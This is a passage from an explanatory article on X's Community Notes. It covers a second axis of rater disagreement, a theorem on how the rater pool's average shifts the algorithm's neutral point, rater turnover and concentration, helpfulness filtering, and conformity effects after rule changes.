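Immigration notes divide raters on the first axis more than any other topic does, yet on average they sit almost at zero on the second. Notes on COVID and Ukraine are far out on the second axis. These are subjects on which people disagree about whether to believe official sources as well as about policy. The spread of notes within each topic gives a similar picture. Immigration, election and gun notes lie in a nearly flat band along the first axis, while notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza run diagonally and vary about as much on the second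 axis as on the first. (Notes on AI and technology sit close to the scam notes on the first axis.)

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results fit this reading, since one would expect an anti-elite component in X's single axis if the model were combining two divides. The correlation between authors' positions and those of their notes gives some further support. It is 0.538 on the first axis and 0.358 on the second, even though the algorithm does not use the identity of a note's author. Part of the correlation could arise because authors write and rate within the same subjects.

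*Two Fault Lines* reports several limitations that weaken the case for the label. The researchers have no direct measure of any rater's trust in institutions. Their keyword search assigned a topic to only 21% of notes, mostly ones in English. The second axis from the COVID and Ukraine test also doesn't clearly match the second axis from the full fit, because it correlates equally weakly with both of the full fit's axes (−0.26 and 0.26). The two pieces of evidence may therefore concern different divides.

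The second axis may partly reflect things other than viewpoint. Raters' leniency and their distance from the centre of the first axis together explain 9.6% of the variation on the second axis among raters with at least 50 ratings. The groups into which X sorts contributors, by region, country or language, explain 7.1%, compared with 3.9% for the first axis. The position of Greek notes may be another sign of this. They are closer to zero than other notes on the first axis but further from zero on the second, at 0.46 on average compared with 0.31 for all notes.

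Among raters with at least 50 ratings, the distribution on the first axis has two peaks, one on each side of zero, so it makes sense to speak of camps. On the second axis, raters form a single continuous spread at every level of activity, so a rule that counts raters "on each side" would have no natural gap at which to divide them.

### What happens to notes that split the second axis

The second axis, which the model leaves out, is closely related to which notes get published. *Two Fault Lines* examines the fifth of notes that divide raters least on the first axis, which should be the easiest to publish because left and right judge them alike. Among those with at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the notes nearest zero on the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Without the minimum, the published share fell from 45.8% to 2.7%. Notes far out on the second axis attract fewer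 ratings, which explains some of this steeper relative fall and is why a fair comparison needs the minimum.

X would still withhold these notes if it added a second axis to its model but kept its publication rule. The researchers refit the ratings with one axis and with two, and compared the consensus scores. From the notes nearest zero on the second axis to those furthest out, the average score fell from 0.793 to 0.581 in the one-axis fit and from 0.801 to 0.563 in the two-axis fit. (These scores are on the refit's own scale, so X's limit of 0.40 doesn't apply to them.) X's limit on a note's position doesn't explain why it withholds these notes either, since the one-axis fit puts them nearer the neutral point than most. Some of them may be less helpful.

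The arithmetic behind the consensus score explains why the extra axis can make so little difference. Suppose that 20 people rate a note, ten on the left and ten on the right. Everyone who trusts institutions marks it helpful and everyone who distrusts them marks it not helpful, whatever their politics. Trust is equally common on the left and the right. With two axes, the model attributes the split to trust and gives the note a consensus score of 0.5, just as it did for the note with three supporters and one opponent. With one axis, left and right explain nothing, so the score is simply the share of raters who approved. Leaving out the penalties and the general average, the result depends on the mix of raters:

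| Raters who trust institutions | Consensus score with one axis | Consensus score with two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Leaving out the axis has no effect on a note's score when the two groups rate it in equal numbers. If one group dominates, the one-axis score is a plain vote on the missing divide, and whether the note is shown depends on which group that is. The close match between the two sets of real scores suggests that turnout was roughly balanced on average, though individual notes could still have had large imbalances.

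Even with balanced turnout, the one-axis model gives roughly the same score and position to a note that everybody finds mediocre and to a note that half the raters endorse and half reject. A platform might want to treat the two differently. The researchers leave open whether it should, since X would publish fewer notes than it does now if it required agreement across both divides, and more if it accepted agreement across either.

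A rumour about the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election shows how hard it can be to tell the divides apart. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. None of the roughly fifty notes written to correct it appeared, because raters could not agree on verifiable facts. Raters might have split by party, by whether they trust election officials, or by both. X's model cannot separate these divides because it has only one axis.

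Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that the reverse error is also possible for non-political notes, where raters who agree for a shared reason could look like opponents coming together. Because 76.6% of ratings concern political posts, a rater's position mostly reflects politics and contains little about, say, which football club they support. If two fans of the same club, one on the left and one on the right, approved a note that favours their team, this would count as agreement across a divide. Non-political posts did receive Helpful notes more often than political ones, at 18.5% against 11.9%, but this could also be because people agree more about non-political subjects, or because people who post about politics are quicker to delete their posts after a correction. The researchers could not separate these explanations without the deleted posts.

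A low publication rate can reflect too few ratings rather than disagreement on either axis. *Two Fault Lines* finds that X published 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes, but Greek notes receive about half as many ratings. When the researchers weighted the Greek notes to match the worldwide distribution of ratings per note, the rate rose to 11.68%. The same method raised the Korean rate from 14.19% to 22.83%. Of the ten language groups compared, only Hindi remained below the worldwide rate. In most small languages, a note fails because too few people from any camp have rated it, so adding a second axis to the model would not help.

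## How the average rater sets the neutral point

In the earlier example of three supporters and one opponent, the note's consensus score was 0.5 regardless of how many raters were on each side. That result depended on fixing every rater's position at +1 or −1. A real fit has to estimate both the positions and where zero lies on the axis. In *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) proved that the ratings cannot determine where zero belongs. They also showed that, under certain conditions, the penalties in the formula place zero between the truly neutral position and the raters' average position. New raters can therefore move the neutral point and, with it, the consensus scores of existing notes.

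### Why ratings cannot identify a neutral rater

Setting aside the general average and the raters' leniency, the model fits a straight line to a note's ratings plotted against the raters' positions. The slope of the line is the note's position, and its height at zero is the consensus score, which is the rating the model predicts from someone at the neutral point.

In the four-person example, the line rises from 0 for the opponent at −1 to 1 for the supporters at +1, so its height at zero is 0.5. If the neutral point moves 0.5 closer to the supporters, they are at +0.5 and the opponent is at −1.5. The line is the same, but its height at the new zero is 0.75, so the same four ratings give the note a higher consensus score.

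The general proof takes two lines of algebra. Write *q* for a note's consensus score, *v* for its position and *u* for a rater's position, so that the rating is *q* + *uv*. Then subtract a constant *g* from every rater's position and add *gv* to every note's score:

new rating = (*q* + *gv*) + (*u* − *g*)*v*

new rating = *q* + *gv* + *uv* − *gv* = *q* + *uv* = old rating

The terms in *g* cancel for every rater and every note, so every value of *g* fits the ratings equally well, however many ratings there are.

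In an example from Gamba and colleagues, three people each rate two notes on an open-ended scale, so ratings can fall below 0 or above 1. Note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left, at −1. Note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right, at +1.

| Rater's position | Position after a shift of 1 | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
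| 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

With the original positions, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6. After the shift, A scores −0.2 and B scores 1.6. Both versions reproduce all six ratings exactly, but they rank the notes in opposite orders. A neutral person rates notes by quality alone, so finding the correct order requires knowing who is neutral, which can't be determined from the ratings.

A large enough shift in raters' positions, in the right direction, reverses the order of any two notes with different positions. Any scoring method that uses only the ratings, not just matrix factorization, must give the same answer for the shifted and unshifted versions, so it is wrong in one of them. The sign and scale of the axis are also arbitrary, but changing them does not reorder the consensus scores. Gamba and colleagues checked every change to the fitted numbers that preserves all the predicted ratings and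 found that only the shift in raters' positions can reorder the notes.

### How the penalties choose a neutral point

A shift doesn't change the errors, but the algorithm still returns a single answer because it also minimizes the penalties. The penalties alone therefore determine how large *g* is.

The penalty on raters' positions is smallest when those positions average zero, which pulls the neutral point towards the pool mean. The penalty on consensus scores pulls it back. A shift adds *gv* to each score, and if quality is unrelated to position, this spreads the scores out and makes their squares larger on average. That penalty is therefore smallest when *g* is zero, at the truly neutral position. The two pulls balance at

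neutral point = *s* × pool mean

where *s* is a fraction between 0 and 1 (and no longer a note's score, as in the earlier example). Its value is *R* / (*R* + *N*). *R* is the penalty weight on raters' positions, times the number of raters, times the square of the factor by which the fit rescales their positions. *N* is the penalty weight on consensus scores, times the number of notes, times the notes' average squared position.

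If the penalty on consensus scores is far heavier than the penalty on raters' positions, *s* approaches 0 and the ranking of the notes approaches their true ranking by quality. But the heavy penalty also shrinks all the scores towards zero, so they may carry little information.

If the penalty on raters' positions is far heavier, *s* approaches 1 and the neutral point approaches the pool mean. The height of a note's line at the average rater's position is the note's average rating, so at this limit the algorithm would rank notes by their average rating, like the kind of vote count it replaced at Twitter. If the four raters in the earlier example are the whole pool, their mean position is 0.5 and the line's height there is 0.75, which equals the raw approval of 75%.

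X's penalty on consensus scores is five times its penalty on positions, which favours a small *s*, but *s* also depends on how strongly positions affect ratings. If there are as many notes as raters, the pool mean is near zero, and the penalties on rater and note positions are equal, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + penalty ratio × typical effect of position on a rating). With a ratio of 5, *s* is about 0.17 if position typically moves a rating by a full point, and 0.5 if it moves a rating by 0.2, which is more realistic on a scale from 0 to 1. These values come from an idealized theorem, not from measurements of X, but they suggest that X's heavier penalty doesn't make the problem negligible.

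### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to ratings that follow the formula exactly, with one axis and very weak squared penalties. Raters' positions must vary, and the notes' qualities and positions must each average zero. The general average and the raters' leniency must also be zero or cancel out, and leniency must be unrelated to position. Noise in the ratings scatters the result but doesn't remove the bias. Gamba and colleagues showed that the neutral point still approaches the same fraction of the pool mean as the noise shrinks.

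The assumption that a note's quality is unrelated to its position is the one most likely to fail on a real platform. Suppose one party's politicians post more falsehoods during some period. Notes that correct them might be better than average and would sit mostly on the other party's side. The penalty on consensus scores would then favour a neutral point on the opposite side from the better notes, so the algorithm would underrate them even if the rater pool were balanced.

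In the three-rater example, the raters' mean position is 0.5, and the theorem's formula puts the neutral point at about 0.26. The assumption fails slightly because the better note is the one on the left. When Gamba and colleagues accounted for this, they got about 0.31. Either value is enough to put B above A.

### How new raters can reverse two notes

Two notes alone can't satisfy the theorem's conditions, so this example assumes that A and B belong to a large set of notes whose positions average zero and are unrelated to quality. A's fitted score is 0.8 − *g* and B's is 0.6 + *g*, where *g* is the neutral point. B scores higher than A once *g* passes 0.1. If *s* is one half, this happens when the pool mean passes 0.2.

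| Pool mean | Neutral point | Score of note A | Score of note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

A pool mean of 0.2 is not extreme. If raters' positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 58% of raters are to the right of true neutral and 42% are to the left.

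New raters alone can cause the reversal. If people at +1 join a pool of 100 raters whose positions average zero, the notes are tied after 25 have joined, when the pool mean is exactly 0.2. The 26th puts B ahead, assuming that *s* stays at one half. Departures can also cause the reversal. If the pool begins with 50 people at +1 and 50 at −1, B moves ahead when the 17th person at −1 leaves.

None of the remaining raters has changed their mind about either note. The whole table has one neutral point, so the newcomers can move it without rating A or B, as long as their ratings of other notes show where they stand. On X, the change wouldn't take effect until the next prescoring run, and it couldn't alter a status that X had already locked.

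### Tests on simulated ratings

Gamba and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data, where they knew the true answer. Each simulation had 101 raters and 100 notes. They drew the notes' qualities and positions from bell curves centred on zero, and the raters' positions from a bell curve centred on a pool mean that they varied from −2 to 2. They computed the ratings from the formula, added noise, and fitted the model with equal penalties on raters' positions and consensus scores. They repeated each setting ten times.

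Two comparisons gave estimates of the neutral point: the notes' fitted scores against their true positions, and the raters' fitted positions against their true ones. Near the middle of the range, the neutral point was close to half the pool mean. At a pool mean of 2, the theorem predicted 0.80, and the estimates were 0.72 from the notes and 0.78 from the raters. The prediction is below 1, half the pool mean, because *s* falls as the pool becomes more lopsided.

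The ratio of the two penalties also had the predicted effect. At a pool mean of 2, when the penalty on consensus scores was a tenth of the other penalty, the theorem predicted 1.82 and the note-based estimate was 1.69. When it was ten times the other, the theorem predicted 0.09 and the note-based estimate was 0.04. The rater-based estimate matched the theorem less well at ratios above 2, and fell to −0.27 at a ratio of 10. X's ratio of 5 is in the range where the two estimates disagree, so the simulations support the theorem less firmly there.

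Changing the notes' average position from −2 to 2 while keeping the raters balanced did not move the neutral point. So a large number of notes leaning one way would not by itself shift it, though all the simulations kept quality unrelated to position.

Community Notes raters choose among a few labels instead of giving a number, so another test converted each simulated score into a probability of "helpful" and used it to draw a helpful or not helpful rating. At a pool mean of 2, the rater-based estimate was 0.77 and the predicted value was 0.79. The note-based estimate was only 0.57, probably because all very good notes get nearly the same ratings when people can only say yes or no. The test used a logistic loss, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, instead of squared errors. Gamba and colleagues describe X as using a logistic loss, but Wojcik and colleagues give a formula with squared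 errors. This disagreement matters little here because the neutral point followed the pool mean with both losses.

As a tougher test of the result, Gamba and colleagues simulated three other kinds of rater, who don't judge notes the way the formula assumes, and fitted the usual model to their ratings. For each kind, they compared the ten notes with the highest fitted scores to the ten truly best notes and measured how much worse the algorithm's choice was.

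| How the simulated raters judge notes | Quality lost, pool mean 0 | Quality lost, pool mean 2 or −2 |
|---|---|---|
| As the formula assumes | 0.7% | 21.1% |
| A second disagreement also affects ratings | 0.5% | 44.2% |
| Approval falls with the squared distance between rater and note | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| An extra term raises approval when rater and note are both far from zero | 12.3% | 50.4% |

The neutral point followed the pool mean in every case. The theorem's other claim, that a balanced pool recovers the true order, failed in two of them.

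There is evidence that one axis misses a real divide among Community Notes raters. In the simulation, a second disagreement that the axis missed did almost no harm in a balanced pool but doubled the loss in a very lopsided one. The simulated raters were, on average, balanced on that second disagreement, so the test doesn't cover a pool that leans to one side of it. Gamba and colleagues call these tests preliminary.

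### Quality or the raters' satisfaction

Gamba and colleagues assume that each note has a true quality. Under that assumption, the consensus score estimates that quality, and a lopsided rater pool biases the estimate. Goyal and colleagues also read the score this way and call it "note quality". Wojcik and colleagues wanted the algorithm to find notes that were objectively informative as well as widely seen as helpful.

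The same formula can also be read as measuring how satisfied the raters are, with no position on the axis being inherently neutral. When *s* is 1, publishing the notes with the highest scores gives the raters the greatest possible average satisfaction. When *s* is smaller, the score falls between the average rater's judgement and that of someone at the supposed neutral position. The ratings can't show which reading is right, since the two differ only in where zero is.

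When 26 right-leaning people join the pool and note B overtakes note A, the algorithm has made an error if its score is an estimate of quality, but not if the score measures satisfaction, because the new pool does prefer B. If the score measures satisfaction, whether the platform should publish B depends on whether the new pool is more like the public it serves than the old pool was. A statement about how an AI system should behave may have no true quality to estimate, in which case the score can only measure satisfaction.

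Gamba and colleagues think the mathematics supports the satisfaction reading. The neutral point reaches the pool mean under a very heavy penalty on raters' positions, even if the better notes are mostly on one side. Under a very heavy penalty on consensus scores, it reaches true neutrality only if quality is unrelated to position. They conclude that the algorithm basically aggregates preferences and recovers quality only in a special case. The argument is sound within their model, although X's penalties are at neither extreme.

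Evidence from outside the ratings table could help show how far the algorithm tracks quality in practice. Wojcik and colleagues collected some by surveying Twitter users. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes somewhat or extremely helpful. A neutral point to the left of centre would produce a gap like this, but so would a general distrust of corrections among Republicans. Gamba and colleagues object that such surveys have the same problem, because survey answers are also ratings. If the sample is representative, though, it is at least clear whose satisfaction the survey measures.

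The surveys also asked respondents whether they agreed with the main claim of a potentially misleading post, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the note. Those who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree than those who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. In a later wave, the effect of notes did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. This is good evidence that the selected notes inform people, but it can't show whether the algorithm passed over equally good notes from one side.

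### The comparison with Condorcet's jury theorem

Gamba and colleagues compare their result to Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a group choosing between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the group's chance of error falls toward zero as it grows. A larger group does worse if each voter is more likely to be wrong.

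The neutral point result and the jury theorem both give conditions on the participants under which a group's judgement can be trusted. The versions of the jury theorem closest to the neutral point result, such as Hawthorne's, require voters to be moderately competent only on average. Similarly, the rater pool doesn't need to contain any neutral raters. If half of the raters are at +2 and half are at −2, the pool mean is zero and the conditions of the neutral point result can still hold.

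The comparison with a jury is weaker for group size. Independent errors cancel out in a large jury, but recruiting more raters with the same mix of views does not reduce the bias from a lopsided pool. The bias can even grow if the algorithm counts each penalty once per rater or note, because adding raters without adding notes then raises *s*. For example, if a pool has a mean of 0.5 and *s* is about one half, the neutral point is at about 0.25. Quadrupling the number of raters, with the same spread of positions and the same notes, raises *s* to about two-thirds and moves the neutral point to about 0.33.

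### Notes near the centre

The shift changes a note's score by *g* times the note's position, so it barely affects notes near the centre of the axis. Gamba and colleagues use this to defend rules that require high approval from both sides. In their model, only high-quality notes with positions near zero pass such a rule, and moving the neutral point hardly changes those notes' scores.

Community Notes' position limit of 0.5 gives it some of this protection. Notes A and B, at −1 and +1, would both fail. The limit still works well when the neutral point moves, because a note's position is the slope of its line, which doesn't depend on where zero is.

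A published note's score can therefore move by at most half as much as the neutral point. With a pool mean of 0.2 and an *s* of one half, the neutral point is at 0.1, and the score of a note within the limit changes by no more than 0.05. This can still determine whether a borderline note is published. A note with a quality of 0.43 at position −0.4 would score 0.39 and stay hidden, while a weaker note with a quality of 0.37 at position +0.4 would score 0.41 and be published. A system that ranked items by consensus score with no position limit would not cap the change in this way.

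### From the theorem to a running system

The theorem describes a fixed pool of raters, but people join and leave Community Notes all the time. The theorem's pool mean counts every rater equally, however many notes they have rated, so a wave of occasional raters could affect it more than their share of the ratings suggests. The pull towards zero on people with few ratings would reduce their influence, though.

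X filters raters between the two fits, and Gamba and colleagues point out that filtering moves the pool mean and therefore the neutral point. The filter uses provisional statuses that depend on the neutral point from the first fit, so a pool that leans one way could lose more raters from the other side and lean further. Gamba and colleagues leave this feedback to future work, along with people joining and leaving, and do not model the many missing ratings in a real table.

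They also derived the neutral point only for a single axis. With more axes, the ratings don't determine the neutral point on any of them, and how the penalties would set these points needs a separate analysis. They have not tested the theorem on real Community Notes ratings either. Nobody knows the true positions of real raters or the true quality of real notes, so checking the neutral point would require outside information, such as notes that experts have already judged.

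## Who rates, and how the rater pool changes

The neutral point partly follows the average rater, so a change in the rater pool can move it. The pool changes as people join and leave, and it also depends on whose ratings X decides to count.

Raters and writers overlap, but most contributors rate notes and never write one. The algorithm learns the axis from ratings, so a change among writers affects the axis mainly by changing which notes raters judge.

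### How people join

In 2022, people could join Community Notes only if they had a phone number from a trusted American carrier, six months on Twitter and a clean record. X still requires the last two. It opened the program to many other countries during 2023 and to the whole world in the second half of 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025).

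Applicants may have to wait. In Canadian parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, a representative of X said that the company admits people every week in a "fair and randomized process". Random selection makes it harder for an organised group to enter together, but it can't make the pool resemble the public because people choose whether to apply.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 930,000 people had written or rated at least one note by December 2024, 1.28 million by December 2025 and 1.41 million by June 2026. About a third of the people in the last figure therefore arrived in the final 18 months. (R Street Institute found almost exactly the same number of accounts in X's enrolment file in March 2026, so the totals may not all count the same thing.)

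These totals include everyone who has since stopped contributing. About 605,000 people rate or write a note in a month, and about 40,000 of them write one. Now that every country is eligible, X can no longer expand the pool by adding countries, so the pool's make-up depends on who applies and who leaves.

### How long writers and raters stay

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues grouped writers by when they wrote their first note and checked how many were still writing a year later.

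| First note written in | Still writing one year later |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% |
| Second half of 2023 | 40% |
| First half of 2024 | 34% |
| Second half of 2024 | 31% |

Only 29% of the earliest group were still writing notes after two years. Shorter-term retention also fell, according to Mantzarlis's Indicator article on an earlier version of the study. Of the people who wrote their first note in January 2024, 67% wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025.

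Writers who stop writing may go on rating, so these figures don't show how quickly people leave the rater pool. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues did not study how long raters stay. A rough comparison suggests that they stay longer than writers. The 605,000 people active in a month are about 43% of everyone who has ever taken part, while the 40,000 monthly writers are about 14% of the 280,000 people who, by Indicator's count in 2025, had ever written a note. But neither percentage measures retention, because rating a note is much quicker than researching and writing one, and recent arrivals raise the first percentage.

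Most notes never appear, which might discourage their writers. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared people whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. Notes with such close scores should be similar in quality, so publication would be the likely cause of any difference in their writers' later behaviour. Publication raised the chance of writing a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5 points, so the true effect could be zero.

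If having notes published keeps people writing, writers on polarising subjects would tend to leave sooner, because their notes are published less often. Notes would then shift towards uncontroversial subjects, and raters would have fewer chances to show where they disagree. The evidence isn't strong enough to say whether this is happening.

### A fifth of the raters give most of the ratings

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million raters from January 2021 to early December 2025. They found that 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings.

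They summarised the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average gap between all pairs of raters in the number of ratings given, divided by twice the average number per rater. A value of 0 means that everyone rates equally often, and a value close to 1 means that one person does nearly all the rating. Suppose that four people give one rating each and a fifth gives 16. The fifth person, who is 20% of the group, gives 80% of the ratings, and the Gini coefficient is 0.6. The real figure for the whole period is 0.78, which is higher because activity is also very unequal within the busiest fifth and among everyone else.

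| Year | Gini coefficient of ratings per rater |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.69 |
| 2022 | 0.78 |
| 2023 | 0.81 |
| 2024 | 0.79 |
| 2025 | 0.79 |

Nudo and colleagues conclude that activity has become increasingly concentrated in a shrinking core. Their yearly figures support this only up to 2023. Since then concentration has been high but steady, even though hundreds of thousands of people have joined. The coefficient also can't show whether the same people stay at the top from year to year.

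Busy raters tend to return to notes on the same people's posts. In the part of the data where Nudo and colleagues knew who had written the post, the number of different posters a rater covered levelled off at about 430, compared with about 970 when they shuffled the posters at random. The raters who judge notes on a given politician's posts may therefore be a fairly regular group, and may not resemble the whole pool.

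Writing is concentrated too. Since 2024, the top 1% of writers have produced 36% of the helpful notes, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues.

### Which way the pool leans

Because raters are anonymous, Nudo and colleagues inferred each rater's leaning from 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts that earlier researchers had labelled Democratic or Republican. If a note says a Democrat's post is misleading, a helpful rating counts as a signal against Democrats, and a not-helpful rating counts as a signal for them. The signals reverse for notes arguing that a post is not misleading.

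For each person with at least 30 such ratings, they then calculated

leaning = [(against Democrats − for Democrats) + (for Republicans − against Republicans)] / all signals

The result runs from −1 (always favours Democrats) to +1 (always favours Republicans). The mean was −0.08 and the median −0.11, a slight Democratic tilt. The distribution for the most active tenth of raters was clearly further towards the Republican end.

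The most active raters were also more polarized. Nudo and colleagues divided raters into tenths by activity, fitted two overlapping bell curves to the leanings in each tenth, and measured how far apart the peaks were relative to their width. Values above 2 indicate two distinct groups. The measure was between 2.7 and 2.9 in the four least active tenths, 3.63 in the second most active and 4.17 in the most active. Part of this rise may be statistical, because a leaning estimated from 30 ratings is less precise than one estimated from thousands, and the imprecision widens the peaks.

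A more serious weakness of the formula is that it depends on which notes a person sees. Suppose someone approves of every accurate correction, whichever party it concerns. If they rate 60 accurate notes correcting Republicans and 40 correcting Democrats, their leaning is (40 − 60) / 100 = −0.2. They look Democratic even though they favoured neither party. Nudo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Republicans' posts are more likely than Democrats' to be flagged as misleading, so a balanced pool could well produce an average leaning of −0.08.

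The Republican shift among the busiest raters is similarly ambiguous. These raters may judge notes more harshly when the notes correct Republicans, or they may mainly seek out notes on Democrats' posts. Nudo and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy for bias in rating behaviour, not for political belief. The measure also places raters from other countries on an American scale, using only their ratings of notes on American posts.

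If both findings hold, the average rater leans slightly Democratic while the average rating may lean Republican. The theorem about the neutral point counts each rater once, but a note's score depends on the ratings it actually receives. The pool could therefore look balanced by one count and lopsided by the other. (The next section describes what happens when researchers remove the most active raters.)

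### Whose ratings X discards

The filter that X applies between its two fits leaves out raters who match the provisional statuses too seldom. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the full formula. A rater needs a score of at least 0.66, where

score = (ratings that matched the outcome − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / eligible ratings

Someone with 30 eligible ratings, 21 of which matched, scores 0.70 and passes. If they had also marked one note helpful that other raters overwhelmingly flagged as harassment, they would score 0.37 and fail.

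Contributors who write notes have to pass two more tests before their ratings count. They must have at least five times as many Helpful notes as Not Helpful ones, and their notes must average a consensus score of at least 0.05. A writer with four Helpful notes and one Not Helpful note fails the first test.

The score uses only notes that reached a decision, which most never do, so it doesn't penalize a committed partisan for disagreeing with opponents over undecided notes. The rule penalizes people more when they dissent along a divide that the axis leaves out. In the earlier example, 16 of 20 raters approved a note because they trusted institutions, and the one-axis model gave it a score of 0.8, high enough for publication. The four who distrusted institutions would each have a mismatch on their record. If this happened often, X would drop them from the second fit, and the remaining pool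 would look more united than the contributors are.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, apply the whole procedure to ratings from 2021 and 2022. Between July 2021 and February 2022, 6,155 people rated English-language notes, and 2,196 of them remained after filtering. Between March and September 2022, the number of raters more than doubled to 12,813, but the number who remained and determined the scores was almost unchanged at 2,171. Many newcomers had probably not yet made ten ratings, so their removal doesn't mean that they disagreed with the consensus.

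### How raters respond to the rules

Twitter changed the rules twice in 2022, so researchers can compare behaviour before and after each change. On 28 February it replaced the 84% rule with the bridging algorithm. Raters saw a banner announcing the new rule. In September it introduced rating impact, a score that rises when a rater's rating matches the note's final status.

Bertani and colleagues studied the first change and found that the two peaks in raters' positions, one on each side of the axis, became less pronounced after the switch. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions before and after the switch was 12.8 percentage points for all raters and 9.0 points for those who took part in both periods, so turnover alone can't explain the change. The peaks declined gradually, as one might expect if people were adapting.

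Estimated positions can also change because the axis does, so Bertani and colleagues ran a check that doesn't use positions. They built a network linking each rater to the writers whose notes that person had mostly approved or mostly rejected. They then measured how neatly it divided into two camps, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect division. The value fell from 0.74 to 0.65, or to 0.62 when they kept only raters from the first period. People rejected one another's notes more often, with the share of negative links rising from 32% to 39%, but the rejections followed the camps less strictly.

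Bertani and colleagues suggest that raters may have marked notes not helpful because this was an easy way to earn rating impact. The timing doesn't fit, because Twitter introduced rating impact only in the last month of their data. The topics of the notes may also have changed. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and *Two Fault Lines* found that notes on the war divide raters along a second axis as much as along the main one. An influx of such notes could weaken the old camps and produce more rejections without any change in how people rate. Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics and acknowledge that their design cannot establish a cause.

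Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied the second change and interpreted a similar pattern less favourably. They reran X's December 2022 code for each week from June 2022 to May 2023, using all ratings up to that week. After 1 October 2022, the share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The average distance from the middle among those who remained in it also fell, from 0.52 to 0.41, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

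To separate changes in behaviour from the arrival of new people, Alimohammadi and colleagues compared people who were rating before October with people who joined between October and the start of January. The smaller camp's share of the early raters fell from 31.4% to 24.8%, while its share of the new raters hardly changed, from 50.3% to 49.5%. The new raters were more evenly split than the early ones, so their arrival can't explain the decline. With the 2025 version of X's starting procedure, which makes the axis more stable, the smaller camp's share of early raters fell by 3.0 points instead of 6.6.

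This comparison accounts for a moving neutral point, which would have shifted early and new raters by the same amount. But a rotation of the axis can shift raters by different amounts, depending on which notes they have rated, so it could explain some of the apparent conformity.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also found that people changed which notes they rated. Among 1,052 early raters, the share of ratings on controversial subjects fell 7.5 points more in the smaller camp than in the larger one. The smaller camp did not rate less overall, so its members seem to have moved to less controversial notes. This would leave divisive notes with fewer of the raters whose approval they need. But the result depends on a rough sorting of subjects. They counted climate as uncontroversial, although *Two Fault Lines* found that climate notes divide left and right more than COVID notes do.

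The model's average squared error on the following week's ratings also rose by 76% after the change. Raters who hide their views would make ratings harder to predict from past positions, but so would a larger and more varied pool. Twitter also relaxed its standard for helpful notes at about the same time, and Elon Musk's takeover in October led to much wider access.

Alimohammadi and colleagues then worked out what conformity would do to the algorithm if it were the cause. In their model, people give a rating between their honest view and the outcome they expect:

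rating given = *w* × honest view + (1 − *w*) × expected outcome

The weight *w* is smaller for controversial notes, where the model assumes more pressure to conform. Under this model, the algorithm would provably estimate some notes' consensus scores wrongly, however many ratings it had. It would also place people who belong mildly to the smaller camp on the larger camp's side. If such a person approved of a note from the larger camp, the algorithm would count the approval as support from the note's own side rather than as agreement across the divide.

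Bertani and colleagues regard weaker camps as a success of the bridging algorithm, while Alimohammadi and colleagues regard them as a loss of honest disagreement. Ratings can't settle this, because someone who has become fairer and someone who has started to play it safe may rate notes the same way. A survey asking contributors what they privately think of notes they have rated could distinguish the two.

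Bertani and colleagues asked outsiders to judge 160 notes, half from an earlier period and half from a later one. The later notes had a higher average helpfulness score (28.8 versus 15.5, on a scale from −100 to 100), but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear improvement in the notes would not show that raters were being honest.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

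Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how well the model predicts their ratings, rather than by their agreement with the outcome. Their method fits the usual model, calculates the average squared error of its predictions for each person, and then fits the model again with each person's ratings weighted by one divided by that error. Someone with an average squared error of 0.05 gets a weight of 20, and someone with an error of 0.20 gets a weight of 5. A person who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps their influence as long as their position on the axis predicts the disagreement.

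They tested this on ratings from mid-2023 to June 2024 by predicting each week's ratings from earlier ones. The method's median error was 28% lower than the standard model's, but its mean error was only 5.7% lower, so it improved typical predictions much more than it reduced large errors.

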